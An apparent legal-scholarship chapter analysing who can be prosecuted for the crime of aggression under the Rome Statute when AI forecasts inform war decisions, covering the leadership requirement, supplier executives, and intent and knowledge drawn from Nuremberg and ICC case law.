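After establishing that a state committed a manifest act of aggression, a prosecutor must still identify whom to charge. Analysts, engineers, procurement officials and several companies may have shaped an AI forecast before it reached the president. In most criminal cases, a prosecutor would sort these people into perpetrators and accomplices. For aggression, the prosecutor must first establish how much power each of them had over the state. Anyone with too little power cannot be charged with the crime, even if they knew the aggression was coming and helped bring it about.

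### Why the system cannot be a defendant

Under Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute, the ICC can try only natural persons (human beings), so it cannot try the software, the company that sells it or the ministry that runs it. At the 1998 Rome conference, France proposed letting the court try companies as well, but the proposal failed. According to *Of Code and Consequence*, some writers think the proposal was misplaced because prosecutors can already charge the industrialists behind a company.

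In 1946 the Nuremberg judges rejected the defence lawyers' argument that only states could break international law, writing that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities." In *The actus reus of the crime of aggression*, Hajdin extends this reasoning to a drone that bombs a village without human direction. He argues that only people act in criminal law, so the law must impute the bombing to a person and treat the drone as a means. A missile battery that fires by itself and a program that recommends war are means in the same sense.

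A leader therefore cannot pass guilt to the machine. The law on aggression also excludes most of the people who worked on it, so there may be no one else who is guilty.

### Why accomplices must be leaders too

International criminal law normally extends well beyond the person who physically commits the crime. Article 25(3) of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly or through someone else, and those who order, encourage or assist it. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* describes participation broadly, to include people who facilitate a crime or allow it to happen. A junior officer who knowingly helps a superior to massacre prisoners can be an accomplice to a war crime.

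The states that drafted the crime of aggression disagreed about whether to apply these rules to it, a dispute Hajdin traces through the negotiating papers. A 2002 draft made it a crime for a leader to order an act of aggression or participate actively in one, and it excluded the general rules on participation. Under a rival proposal, all of Article 25 would apply, as it does to the other crimes. Delegates chose the rival proposal in 2007, but by itself it might have made an accomplice of any soldier who fought in an illegal war or any factory manager who made shells for it.

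Article 25(3 bis) of the Rome Statute limits every form of participation in the crime of aggression to people who meet the leadership requirement. *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2019), a handbook for governments by Liechtenstein's UN mission and partner institutes, explains that the court will therefore hold aiders and abettors responsible only if they too are leaders.

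The rule limits whom the ICC's prosecutors can pursue under the policy they published in December 2025 on crimes committed or assisted by cyber means. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy covers aggression and recognises the need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility. GMA Network quotes the prosecutors as ready to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of such crimes. That could include an engineer who facilitates a war crime, but not one who facilitates a war of aggression, unless the engineer also helps to run the country.

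### From "shape or influence" to "control or direct"

The tribunals that tried German leaders after the Second World War used looser wording. In the High Command case of 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officers for crimes against peace, among other charges. The judges looked for the power "to shape or influence" state policy, whatever the defendant's rank, and knowledge that an aggressive war was intended. A defendant with both was guilty if he furthered the war, but not if he used his power to hinder it.

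The High Command tribunal acquitted all the officers of crimes against peace, although they were heavily involved in Germany's wars. The judges reasoned that commanders and staff officers below the policy level do not commit the crime by planning, preparing for and fighting campaigns. The outcomes differed for Alfred Jodl and his deputy, Walter Warlimont. Jodl was chief of the armed forces' operations staff and worked directly with Hitler, and the main Nuremberg tribunal convicted him of crimes against peace in 1946. Warlimont worked on many of the same plans, but the High Command tribunal convicted him of war crimes and acquitted him of crimes against peace.

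Postwar courts also cleared industrialists of aggression. In the IG Farben case of 1948, another American tribunal acquitted 23 executives of the chemical company of crimes against peace, calling them "followers and not leaders". They included Carl Krauch, who had held a government post supervising chemical production. In the Krupp case, the judges dismissed the aggression charges against the arms maker's directors after the prosecution presented its evidence. A court in the French occupation zone convicted the steel magnate Hermann Röchling of waging aggressive war, but an appeal court reversed that part of the verdict in 1949.

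The Farben tribunal nevertheless said that people in industry, like politicians and soldiers, could be liable if they were responsible for forming and carrying out policy. The Krupp judges said expressly that they were not ruling out the conviction of an industrialist.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, built on such passages in *Retreat from Nuremberg* (2007), written while states were still negotiating. He argued that the post-war tribunals had rejected a test as narrow as "control or direct", which the drafters presented as the Nuremberg rule in modern language. He thought the new wording would exclude private businessmen and officials of one state who are complicit in another state's aggression, both of whom the tribunals had been willing to convict.

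Heller is persuasive about the wording, since many people can influence a policy that they have no power to direct. But "retreat" is a little strong given what the tribunals did. The judges announced a wide test but applied it strictly, and no conviction of a private industrialist for aggression survived. The change in wording matters more for powerful insiders who advise and administer. In 1949 an American tribunal convicted officials including Hans Lammers, who ran Hitler's chancellery, of crimes against peace. Someone in his position today could argue that he managed a dictatorship's paperwork but did not direct its policy.

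The word "effectively" in Article 8 bis points to actual power, so a person without high office might qualify and a figurehead president might not. The Liechtenstein handbook notes that more than one person can hold such a position. No court has yet applied the test, and most cases about AI advice would depend on where strong influence ends and actual direction begins.

It is also uncertain whether leaders can be charged over another state's aggression. The Elements of Crimes require the accused to lead the state that committed the aggression, while Article 25(3 bis) refers only to "a State". If a government passes a doctored AI forecast to an ally to draw it into a war, the wording of the Elements prevents that government's leader from being a perpetrator of the ally's crime. The looser wording of Article 25(3 bis) leaves some room to charge the leader as an accomplice.

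### Heads of government, ministers and chiefs of staff

For a head of government who commands the armed forces, a prosecutor would usually need little more than the constitution, the order to attack and evidence that both reflected who was actually in control. A minister's position depends on how the government works. Where a cabinet decides on war collectively, a vote could be evidence of a share in control, provided that the cabinet was really deciding and not just approving a decision already made. A defence minister who can order troops across a border is an obvious candidate for prosecution, unlike an agriculture minister who learned of the war only after it had begun.

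The title "chief of staff" is a poor guide to whether an officer can be charged. Some chiefs command forces, while the chairman of the US joint chiefs is by statute the president's principal military adviser and commands no troops in the field. A prosecutor would have to show what a particular chief could actually order or block. Jodl's conviction suggests that a soldier who works closely with a leader to plan a war can be charged, though the court that convicted him did not apply today's legal wording.

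A leader who followed a machine's recommendation should still meet the leadership requirement, even if they argue that the decision was not really their own. The requirement concerns the power to decide, and a president who approves every recommendation without reading it has that power but uses it badly. ICC judges have reasoned similarly about other crimes. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, they wrote that people who are absent from the scene may still control a crime "because they decide whether and how the offence will be committed". Software may determine much of how force is used, but a leader who can reject its recommendations still decides whether to use force.

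A better version of the argument starts from the point in Bechrakis's *Code of War* (2026) that AI systems shape the options from which a person chooses. If a system ranks six forms of attack and omits negotiation, the leader's choice is narrower than it looks. However, leaders have always chosen from options prepared by their staff, and a head of government can ask for another, so the omission does not take away the leader's control. It could matter a good deal to what the leader knew, which is a separate part of the prosecutor's case.

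Automated self-defence is more difficult, because a head of government may have no chance to refuse before the system fires. If the leader in office approved the conditions for firing, the prosecutor would examine that approval. If a predecessor approved them, the prosecutor would want evidence of a positive step by the current leader, such as renewing the authority or ordering the vehicles into a disputed strait during a crisis. Hajdin notes that an omission counts as criminal conduct only where the law imposes a duty to act, and it is not obvious that leaving a system switched on would be enough.

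### National security advisers

A national security adviser typically commands nobody. Under the High Command test, an adviser who could shape policy and knowingly pushed it towards aggressive war would have been at serious risk of conviction. Under the present test, the prosecutor needs evidence that the adviser's role went beyond giving advice. That evidence might be instructions that ministries treated as orders, or decisions that the adviser made and the president signed unread.

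AI gives advisers a new way to influence a decision without giving orders. An adviser may choose which model the president's office consults, word the question put to it, and decide which of several outputs goes into the briefing. An adviser who forwards only the alarming output has clearly influenced the decision. Whether that amounts to directing the state depends on how much the president relied on the briefing. The argument for effective direction is much stronger if the adviser controlled everything the president read about the crisis than if the president also heard from the intelligence chiefs and the foreign minister.

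The worst case is an adviser who knowingly gives the president a false forecast in order to start a war. Article 25(3) covers committing a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent, as the president may be because of an honest mistake of fact. But Article 25(3 bis) requires the adviser to be a leader as well, and the adviser's lawyers would argue that tricking a president once is different from being in a position to direct the state. If the court accepted both defences, neither the president nor the adviser would be convicted.

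A court could avoid that result by reasoning that someone who can reliably cause the president to order an attack is in fact directing military action. I think that reading is consistent with the word "effectively", but "position" fits standing authority better than a successful deception.

### Officials who build the system into the decision process

Officials between the supplier and the leader buy the system, connect it to intelligence feeds, set its alert thresholds and write the procedure for using its output. Their technical choices can matter more than a minister's speech. If an official lowers an alert threshold, a signal that used to reach the duty officer as "attack possible" may reach the head of government as "attack likely".

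The High Command judgment would make it hard to prosecute a colonel who adjusted an AI system's threshold. If staff officers who drew up invasion plans were below the policy level, the colonel almost certainly is too, and today's test is narrower than the one those judges used. The prosecutor would have to show that the accused had authority over when the state would fight, and evidence of technical responsibility for the system would not prove this.

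Automated self-defence is the most plausible example. A senior official might, without asking any minister, approve the conditions under which armed vessels open fire on another state's ships. That official has decided in advance when the state will use force, which looks much more like directing military action than maintaining software. If the cabinet reviewed and approved the conditions, the cabinet was in control and the official carried out its policy.

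Governments can therefore affect who could be prosecuted by deciding who must approve such settings. A technical office may have no one senior enough to count as a leader, whereas a court could try a minister who had to sign off on the settings.

### When configuring a system becomes planning or preparation

Besides being a leader, the accused must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act of aggression. The post-war judgments do little to clarify these four terms. Hajdin cites the lawyer Carrie McDougall, who surveyed those cases and found it impossible to draw firm definitions of planning, preparing or initiating from them.

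Hajdin proposes treating planning, preparation, initiation and execution as stages on the way to a collective act, and the individual's conduct as a contribution to one of them. Planning means helping to devise a proposal for a particular use of force. Preparation means creating the conditions for it, for instance by acquiring weapons, readying troops or using the media to persuade the public that war is necessary. Initiation covers the strategic decisions that lead directly to force, and execution covers what follows. How large the contribution must be is still unsettled. For other crimes, the ICC has required an essential contribution from those who jointly commit the crime, and Hajdin reads its case law as requiring a significant one from accomplices.

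On this account, ordering a decision-support system is not normally planning or preparation, even if war follows years later. The Nuremberg judges reasoned similarly about weapons when they acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, the banker and minister who had financed Germany's early rearmament. They held that rearming was not a crime in itself, and that the prosecution had to prove Schacht did it as part of a plan for aggressive war. A government that buys an early-warning model to protect its borders has a stronger case than Schacht did.

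Tuning a system to favour attack can be different. Consider a defence minister who has decided to invade a neighbour and needs the cabinet's support. The minister tells officials to remove data suggesting that the neighbour is not a threat, and to lower the model's threshold for predicting an attack until it predicts one. The minister then presents the result as independent analysis. The forecast now has the role that Hajdin attributes to wartime propaganda, with ministers as its audience. This should count as preparation, and may also be planning if the altered forecast becomes part of the proposal on which the cabinet votes.

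Liability depends largely on whether the tuning was aimed at a particular use of force. A minister might order a sensitive setting for every neighbour, accepting false alarms because missing a real attack would be catastrophic. If a false alarm then led to war, the minister would have contributed to it in an ordinary sense, but nobody was proposing an attack when the minister chose the setting. Even if a court accepted so distant a contribution, it would still have to find the required intent and knowledge, and it would consider the minister's awareness that false alarms were likely as part of that question.

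A stricter reading of "planning" would help many defendants. Freiburg and Zimmermann, two commentators whom Hajdin cites, think that a planner must attend the crucial meetings in person and give input there. This requirement suits a war planned in meetings, but applied literally it would not cover a leader who shaped the plan from a distance by dictating what the software would recommend. There is no good reason to treat that leader more leniently than a colleague who spoke at the meeting. A prosecutor could instead rely on "preparation", which has no such requirement.

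Leaving office before an attack does not necessarily protect a leader either. Hajdin imagines a high military official who does much to plan the bombardment of an enemy capital but steps down before a successor orders it. He would judge each of them by the act that resulted from their contribution. A minister who had an AI system rigged to recommend a specific attack could therefore remain liable after leaving office if the attack resulted from the rigging. If the next government discarded the system and invaded for its own reasons, the invasion would not have resulted from the rigging.

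The philosopher Larry May doubts that one can treat a war as the result of any one person's conduct, since even a dictator needs many others to bring it about. He would have the prosecutor prove the leader's part in the planning, with the state's aggression as background. Hajdin replies that criminal law often links individuals to collective results. Persecution, a crime against humanity, also requires many people, and courts convict individuals for their contributions to it. This matters for AI because a defendant could otherwise list the data suppliers, analysts and programs behind a decision and argue that nobody caused the war.

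### Executives of supplying companies

Besides delivering equipment, companies now develop tools for military decision-making, run cloud services and may work alongside armed forces, according to the Asser Institute's *Who builds the war machine?* (2026). Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts* reports the argument that Palantir, which makes the Maven system, is a defence contractor embedded in the targeting process rather than a neutral provider of infrastructure.

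For an aggression charge at the ICC, a prosecutor would have to show that the executive could effectively control or direct the state's political or military action. It would not be enough that the executive was embedded, sold a forecasting model or knew that the customer was planning a war. The evidence would have to show power over decisions, for example that a chief executive sat in the inner circle and generals obeyed the executive's instructions. Krauch was acquitted even under the wider test, although he held both a seat on a company's board and a government post.

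A dispute in early 2026 shows the power of an AI supplier and its limits. As Bechrakis describes it, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses" and responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts until a federal judge blocked the move on 26 March. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed terms for classified defence work. Bechrakis sees private companies taking over part of the task of limiting force.

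That influence would be relevant to a tribunal applying the High Command test, but it falls well short of control or direction. Anthropic could withhold its own product, but it could not stop the state from punishing it or turning to a competitor. A supplier would come closer to control or direction if the state had no substitute and the company could decide, during a crisis, whether an operation went ahead. Even then, the power to veto an operation differs from the power to start one, and an executive who used the veto to stop an attack would be an unlikely suspect.

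In *Responsibility of Private Individuals for Complicity in a War of Aggression*, Hajdin argues against the dominant view that the leadership requirement shields private helpers, and proposes a framework for charging them as accomplices. He wrote after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine revived interest in prosecuting aggression. In a shorter version, Just Security's *Complicity in a War of Aggression*, he also maintains that the "control or direct" test is part of customary international law. The two positions are compatible if the requirement applies to principals but not to accomplices.

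At the ICC, Article 25(3 bis) of the Rome Statute limits liability for aggression to people in a position effectively to control or direct a state's political or military action. A national court or special tribunal need not apply that limit unless its own law contains it. An executive without such control who travels abroad might therefore risk prosecution for aggression in one country but not at the ICC.

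*Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression* (2017) takes a similar position on private accomplices and gives the example of Yair Klein, a retired Israeli soldier who founded a private military company and trained Colombian villagers as mercenaries. A Colombian court convicted him in his absence of teaching military and terrorist tactics, but the conviction did not bring him to justice. His offence was an ordinary national one with no leadership requirement, so prosecutors may find offences of that kind easier to use against a supplier than aggression.

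### Suppliers and war crimes

The leadership requirement applies only to aggression, so a prosecutor who charges an executive with a war crime does not have to show that the executive had any power over the state. The ordinary rules on accomplices apply, and they cover people who supply the means of committing the crime. *Contemporary accomplices?* (Villar Orero, 2026), published in October on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute.

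Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company that sells software for profit can say that it had no such purpose. Article 25(3)(d) may be more useful because it covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and knowing of the group's criminal intention can be enough. A supplier that kept updating its system for a customer after learning that the customer was using it to attack civilians would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

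The precedent for convicting businesspeople is stronger for other international crimes than for aggression. In the Zyklon B case of 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the poison gas used at Auschwitz, and his deputy because they knew how the SS was using it. In the Farben and Krupp trials, the judges acquitted every defendant of crimes against peace but convicted 13 Farben defendants and 11 of the 12 Krupp defendants of other crimes, including plunder and the use of slave labour.

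## What the accused must have known

A prosecutor who has shown that the state committed aggression and that the accused was one of its leaders must still prove the accused's state of mind. A false AI assessment can help the defence more here than at any other stage, because it may explain why the accused did not know the facts that made the war illegal. Whether that ignorance leads to an acquittal depends on Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which sets the required mental element, Article 32, which deals with mistakes, and the Elements of Crimes for aggression.

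### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for every crime the ICC can try, unless the Statute or the Elements provide otherwise. Weisbord (2013), in *The Mens Rea of The Crime of Aggression*, explains how these requirements apply to different parts of a crime. The accused must mean to engage in the conduct. For a consequence, the accused must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". For a circumstance, the accused must be aware that it exists. When a hunter shoots someone, firing the gun is the conduct, the death is the consequence, and the fact that the target was a human being and not a deer is a circumstance.

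The conduct in the crime of aggression is planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression. A president who orders an air strike on a computer's advice means to order it, so the advice does not affect intent. The prosecutor also does not have to prove that the president wanted to break the UN Charter, because neither the definition nor the Elements require that purpose.

The accused's position as a leader is a circumstance, so the accused must know of it. Weisbord argues that a religious leader whose edicts the state bureaucracy obeys could not commit the crime if he did not realise how far his influence extended. An adviser who controls everything the president reads about a crisis might try the same defence, but judges would probably find it hard to believe.

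The Elements, as set out in *Amendments to the Elements of Crimes* (2017), also require the accused to have been aware of the factual circumstances that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter, and of those that made the violation manifest. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused made a legal evaluation of either point. Under Article 32, set out in Public.Law's *Mistake of fact or mistake of law*, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime".

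### Which facts count

The phrase "factual circumstances" leaves open how much the accused must have known. In Weisbord's example, a leader who fires a missile might need to have known that it crossed a border, that the Security Council had not authorised it, or that the Council had expressly warned against using force.

Experts drafted the Elements in April 2009, and Christian Wenaweser, the Liechtenstein diplomat who chaired the states' working group, explained them in a paper that year. He wrote that a leader must have known not only that the state had used force but also the facts that made the force inconsistent with the Charter, such as "the existence or absence of a prior or imminent attack by another state". On this reading, a leader who believed a false report of incoming missiles would lack the required knowledge.

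Weisbord warns that a court could take a narrower view and decide that a leader need only have known that a missile had crossed the border. It could then reject the leader's honest belief in self-defence, whatever the evidence for it. Wenaweser's paper does not bind the judges, but his reading fits the text better. Every leader who uses force abroad, lawfully or not, knows that weapons have crossed a border, so requiring only that knowledge would exclude almost nobody.

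A leader who honestly believed an AI forecast can still have known enough to be guilty. Suppose a leader bombed another country after fully accepting a forecast of a 70 per cent chance that it would attack within two weeks. The leader also knew that no attack had begun and that there was time to call the other government. If those facts made the bombing unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, the leader knew them and was mistaken only about what the law allows. A prosecutor should build the case on facts like these before trying to prove that the leader disbelieved the forecast. A defence of honest belief is much stronger when the system falsely reported a present event, such as missiles already in flight.

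### Why the ICC excludes recklessness

The International Criminal Court's leading ruling on recklessness, meaning going ahead despite awareness of a serious risk, came in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The judges had to decide before trial whether he could face charges of jointly committing his soldiers' crimes. Their *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) held that Article 30 covers neither recklessness nor any lower form of culpability.

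The judges began with the words "will occur". They read this to mean that the accused must have been virtually certain that the consequence would follow unless something unexpected prevented it. If the drafters had wanted to cover people who merely foresee a possibility, the judges reasoned, they could have written "may occur" or "might occur". The drafting history supported this reading. A 1996 draft contained the present wording and, separately, a paragraph defining recklessness. A working group deleted that paragraph at the Rome conference in 1998. The judges also relied on the Statute's rule that courts must construe crimes strictly.

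Pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court found too little evidence that Jean-Pierre Bemba had the state of mind required of a joint perpetrator. They sent him to trial as a commander instead, under a provision with a lower "should have known" test. Both they and the appeals judges who ruled on Thomas Lubanga's conviction in 2014 read "will occur" in the court's statute as virtual certainty.

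Both rulings concern consequences, while the absence of an attack is a circumstance, but their reasoning applies equally well to circumstances. Article 30 requires awareness that a circumstance "exists", not that it "may exist". The deleted paragraph also defined recklessness for both circumstances and consequences, so its removal affected both.

Nobody can be completely sure that a hostile neighbour is not about to attack. If any remaining doubt ruled out knowledge, the ICC could convict hardly any leader who claimed self-defence. Virtual certainty allows for such remote doubts, but it does not cover a leader who thought the warning was probably false yet might well be true.

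### One false warning and four leaders

Suppose a decision-support system reports that a neighbour's bombers are taking off to attack. The head of government orders strikes on the neighbour's airfields, which last three days and kill hundreds of people. The neighbour had not launched any bombers. Assume the court finds a manifest violation of the Charter, so that only the leader's state of mind is in dispute.

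A leader who knew that the report was false can be convicted if they also knew that no attack was coming. The two usually go together, but a leader might know that an aide had invented the computer's report and still believe, on the word of a trusted spy, that the bombers were real. Conviction depends on what the leader believed about the neighbour, and the report is only evidence of that belief.

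The hardest case is a leader who suspected that the report was wrong and chose not to ask. If the leader was virtually certain that it was false, and avoided asking only to be able to deny knowing, they already had the required knowledge. But a court that followed the Bemba decision would have to acquit a leader who thought the report was about as likely to be true as false, because that leader did not know it was false.

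Even serious carelessness does not make a leader guilty if the leader sincerely believed the report. Suppose the leader accepted it within minutes, did not ask why the radar showed nothing, and had never opened a test report in which the ministry's engineers called the system unreliable. The leader still believed that the bombers were coming, and so was not aware that there were none. Many national laws excuse a mistake only if it was both honest and reasonable, but Article 32 does not mention reasonableness, so the leader should be acquitted. The state may still be liable and could have to compensate the neighbour, since even on the lenient view of its standard of care a careless mistake is no excuse.

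Weisbord's reading is less favourable to careless leaders. Because "manifest" is an objective term, he thinks the court would ask what a reasonable leader should have known, and would acquit only if such a leader would not have recognised the violation. But the objective test applies to how serious the violation was, and the prosecutor must separately prove that the accused was aware of the underlying facts. If judges replaced that awareness with what a reasonable leader would have known, they would be convicting people for negligence, which the Bemba decision rules out. No court has yet had to choose between these readings in an aggression case.

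A careless leader could not rely on self-defence under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, which requires the accused to have acted reasonably. But a leader who sincerely believed the attack was real would not need that defence, because an element of the crime would be missing.

A leader who believed the report after careful checks has the same defence and several others. The state's violation may not be manifest, and Article 31 may apply. Weisbord notes that judges would have to decide whether to measure reasonableness against an ideal person or a reasonable person who knew only what the accused knew. The second standard would greatly help a leader whose only source was a system that nobody could question. Careful checks also make the belief more credible, because a leader who telephoned the air force to confirm the report can point to the call, while a careless one may have little except their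 own word.

Acquitting careless leaders can be defended in principle, because criminal punishment is for people who choose to do wrong, and a leader who honestly believes the country is under attack has not chosen aggression. But the rule puts very little pressure on heads of government to order a check, though they are best placed to do so. A leader who asks for a second opinion may face more legal risk than one who does not.

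### How the case against Schacht failed

The case against Hjalmar Schacht, the banker who financed Germany's rearmament, depended on whether he had known that Hitler planned aggressive wars. His acquittal shows how difficult it is to prove such knowledge, even against a well-informed insider.

There was plenty of evidence that Hjalmar Schacht had known of the Nazi plans for aggressive war. The International Military Tribunal, the main Nuremberg court, thought his grasp of German finance put him in a "peculiarly good position" to see that the economic policy made sense only as preparation for war. Before Germany occupied Austria, he set an exchange rate between the two currencies. In a speech in November 1938, he boasted that his economic policy had made the country's armament, and so its foreign policy, possible.

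Schacht replied that he had wanted a strong Germany that other countries would respect, and that he tried to slow rearmament once he discovered its purpose. The record partly supported him. From 1936 he argued for limits on arms spending, though on financial grounds, and his insistence led to his dismissal from his main economic posts. He was also outside Hitler's inner circle. In the part of the judgment reproduced by PHDN, an online archive, the judges wrote that the case against him depended on inferring that he knew of the aggressive plans, and that the prosecution had not proved this beyond a reasonable doubt.

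The Soviet judge dissented. In his opinion, printed in *Trial of German Major War Criminals*, he pointed out that a secret law of 1935 had put Schacht in charge of the war economy. He also argued that Schacht's scheme of promissory notes for financing arms could succeed only if Hitler's aggressive plans succeeded. The dissent is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and the majority may even have thought it the more probable one, but a criminal conviction requires more than probability.

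A defence minister who had studied engineering and approved an AI system's tests would be in a similar position to Schacht. The minister would be well placed to recognise a false alarm, and a prosecutor would want to show that the minister did so. Schacht's acquittal suggests that expertise and access will not be enough if the minister's conduct is consistent with another explanation. It helped Schacht that he had opposed the spending and lost his posts over it. A minister who had asked for the alarm to be checked could similarly argue that the request suggests they did not already know it was false.

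Knowledge also has to be specific. In the Krupp trial, according to a record kept by the Mazal Library, the defense argued for acquittal by reading the Nuremberg judgment to require knowledge of "a concrete aggressive plan against a certain country". The present Elements similarly require awareness of facts about a particular use of force. An official who knew only that the government was generally belligerent and that its software exaggerated threats would not meet that requirement.

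Schacht's defense is risky for other defendants to rely on, because he said that he did eventually discover what the rearmament was for. He said he then tried to slow it down. A leader who lets an air campaign continue after learning that the alarm was false cannot make that argument, and executing an act of aggression is a crime just as initiating one is.

### Deliberate ignorance

The experts at Montreux worried that leaders would avoid legal advice so that they could claim not to know a war was illegal. The Elements remove that incentive by not requiring proof that the leader made a legal evaluation, but leaders still have an incentive to avoid learning the facts.

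Many national courts would treat a leader who deliberately avoided learning the facts as knowing them. Weisbord quotes an American appeals court's description of such wilful blindness as "cutting off of one's normal curiosity by effort of the will". Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The case for applying this rule to aggression is strong. A leader who refuses to hear that an alarm is probably false seems about as blameworthy as one who has heard it, and an acquittal would reward the refusal.

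The ICC would have difficulty adopting the American rule in full. Article 30 does not mention deliberate ignorance, and a high probability is less than the virtual certainty that the judges have required. If awareness of a high probability counted as knowledge, the court would convict some reckless defendants whom the drafters left outside the article.

Judges could also convict many of these leaders by treating avoidance as evidence of knowledge. Suppose an aide starts to say that the radar operators see no bombers, and the leader interrupts and tells everyone present not to put it in writing. The obvious explanation is that the leader already knew what the aide was going to say. The court could then infer actual knowledge, so it would not need a new rule to convict.

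That approach does not work when a leader chose to be less informed long before the crisis. A prime minister who finds long briefings tiresome might tell staff to send only the system's conclusions, without confidence figures or dissenting views. If the system raises a false alarm six months later, the prime minister has no particular reason to doubt it. The instruction was reckless and may count heavily against the state, but it does not prove that the prime minister knew this alarm was false.

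### Inferring knowledge from warnings

Defendants rarely admit knowing that a war was unjustified, so courts infer that knowledge from the circumstances. Weisbord mentions evidence such as the accused's words and actions, the minutes of meetings they attended and the weapons used in the attack. AI systems would add evidence such as test results, confidence scores and records of who opened which report.

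A warning's value as evidence of knowledge depends on its content. A leader who reads that the system "may produce false positives" learns only that there is a risk. Almost every forecasting tool carries such a warning, and if it were enough to prove knowledge, a leader who relied on any of these tools would be guilty whenever it failed. A message that the aircraft in the alert are airliners on scheduled flights is much more damaging, because it contradicts the fact on which the claim of self-defence depends. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the leader received and understood the message, since officials in the ministry may have known something that the leader did not.

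A general warning can come close to proving knowledge if it contains the right figures. Suppose that a system raises a false alarm on one quiet day in a hundred and almost never misses a real attack, and that real attacks come once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Over that period it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. A leader who understood this, and had no other evidence of an attack, would have to regard any single alarm as almost certainly false. But an official could describe the same system as 99 per cent accurate, and a leader who heard only that might sincerely believe that the alarm was almost certainly real.

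The prosecutor would not have to prove that the leader understood how the system worked. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) points out that whether a person can explain a system's behaviour depends on the person as well as the technology. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reports a suggestion that courts should judge users by what they knew of a system's expected effects in the particular situation, not by their technical knowledge. That makes sense for a head of government, who can understand a warning that the system has been wrong every time this month without knowing what training data is.

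### AI output as a pretext

A leader who has already decided on war may use an AI assessment to justify the decision. If the leader never believed the assessment, there was no mistake of fact, and the leader is in the same position as one who knew the report was false. The order of events is likely to be the best evidence. An assessment produced after the decision cannot have been the basis for it, although the leader may already have believed in a threat for other reasons.

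If the leader's office ran the system nine times with different assumptions and showed the cabinet only the run that predicted an attack, the other eight runs are also evidence that the leader knew the case was weak. They are not conclusive, because a worried official might vary the assumptions to see whether the result held up. A court would want to know why the office discarded those runs and whether anyone recorded the reasons at the time.

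Proof that a leader wanted war does not show that they disbelieved the warning. People often believe what suits them, and a president who has wanted to attack a neighbour for years may be sincerely convinced by a bad forecast that others would have rejected. The prosecutor does not have to prove a motive but must always prove knowledge. A strong motive mainly makes the claim of honest belief less credible.

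### Legal advice from a machine

A leader might also ask an AI system whether the planned attack would be lawful. If the system wrongly says yes and the leader believes it, the leader has made a mistake of law. Under Article 32, a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is no defence, but a mistake of law may be one if it negates the mental element. A wrong evaluation of the war's legality normally does not, because the Elements do not require the accused to have made any such evaluation. The system's answer would therefore not excuse a leader who knew that no attack was under way or imminent.

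The same is true when the bad advice comes from human lawyers. The experts at Montreux had in mind the American "torture memos", in which political pressure had distorted supposedly objective legal advice. Officials can distort a program's advice more easily than a government lawyer's, because a program cannot resign in protest and an official can reword the question until the answer is favourable.

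Some legal errors concern what Weisbord calls semi-legal facts. Roger Clark, an international lawyer who represented Samoa in the negotiations, compares them to mistakes in the law of bigamy. A man who thinks polygamy is legal has no defence, but a man who wrongly believes that his first marriage ended in divorce may have one. Wenaweser's list of relevant facts included whether a Security Council resolution exists and what it contains. A leader who believed in a resolution authorising force that an AI system had invented might therefore have a defence, like the man who thought he was divorced.

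An AI system seems more likely to mislead a government into war by misstating a real resolution than by inventing one, because diplomats would know that an invented resolution had never been adopted. If the system's summary left out a condition, such as a deadline that had not yet passed, the leader would be mistaken about the resolution's content and might have a defence. If the summary was accurate but the system concluded that a threat of "serious consequences" authorised invasion, the mistake would be one of legal interpretation and would not provide a defence.

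Defence lawyers could argue that the Elements are too strict. The Elements make legal evaluation irrelevant, which may narrow the defence that Article 32 allows, and Clark notes that the judges ultimately decide whether the Elements are consistent with the Rome Statute. Weisbord also doubts that anyone can know the facts of a manifest violation without some knowledge of the Charter. The argument is most attractive where the law is genuinely disputed, as with strikes against an imminent attack, but the requirement of a manifest violation should already exclude many such cases from the crime. The argument would be no stronger if the advice came from a machine.

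Asking a program for legal advice may even help the prosecutor. Someone who asks whether the state may bomb a neighbour that "has not mobilised but is hostile" has written down the most important fact in the case, that the neighbour had not mobilised. If the leader wrote or read the question, it is evidence that the leader knew there was no sign of an attack. That evidence matters far more than the program's answer.

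### Recklessness and autonomous weapons

Lawyers have had a similar argument about war crimes involving autonomous weapons. Kevin Jon Heller argues that a soldier who destroys a vehicle in the sincere belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, so autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave more harm unpunished than human soldiers do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the law should not accept the existing accountability gap as inevitable. She argues that errors by people and machines compound one another, and that the word "mistake" can hide failures in the whole process of choosing targets. She expects war crimes cases to focus less on direct intent and more on knowledge and risk, and so on whether the people using a system could foresee the harm.

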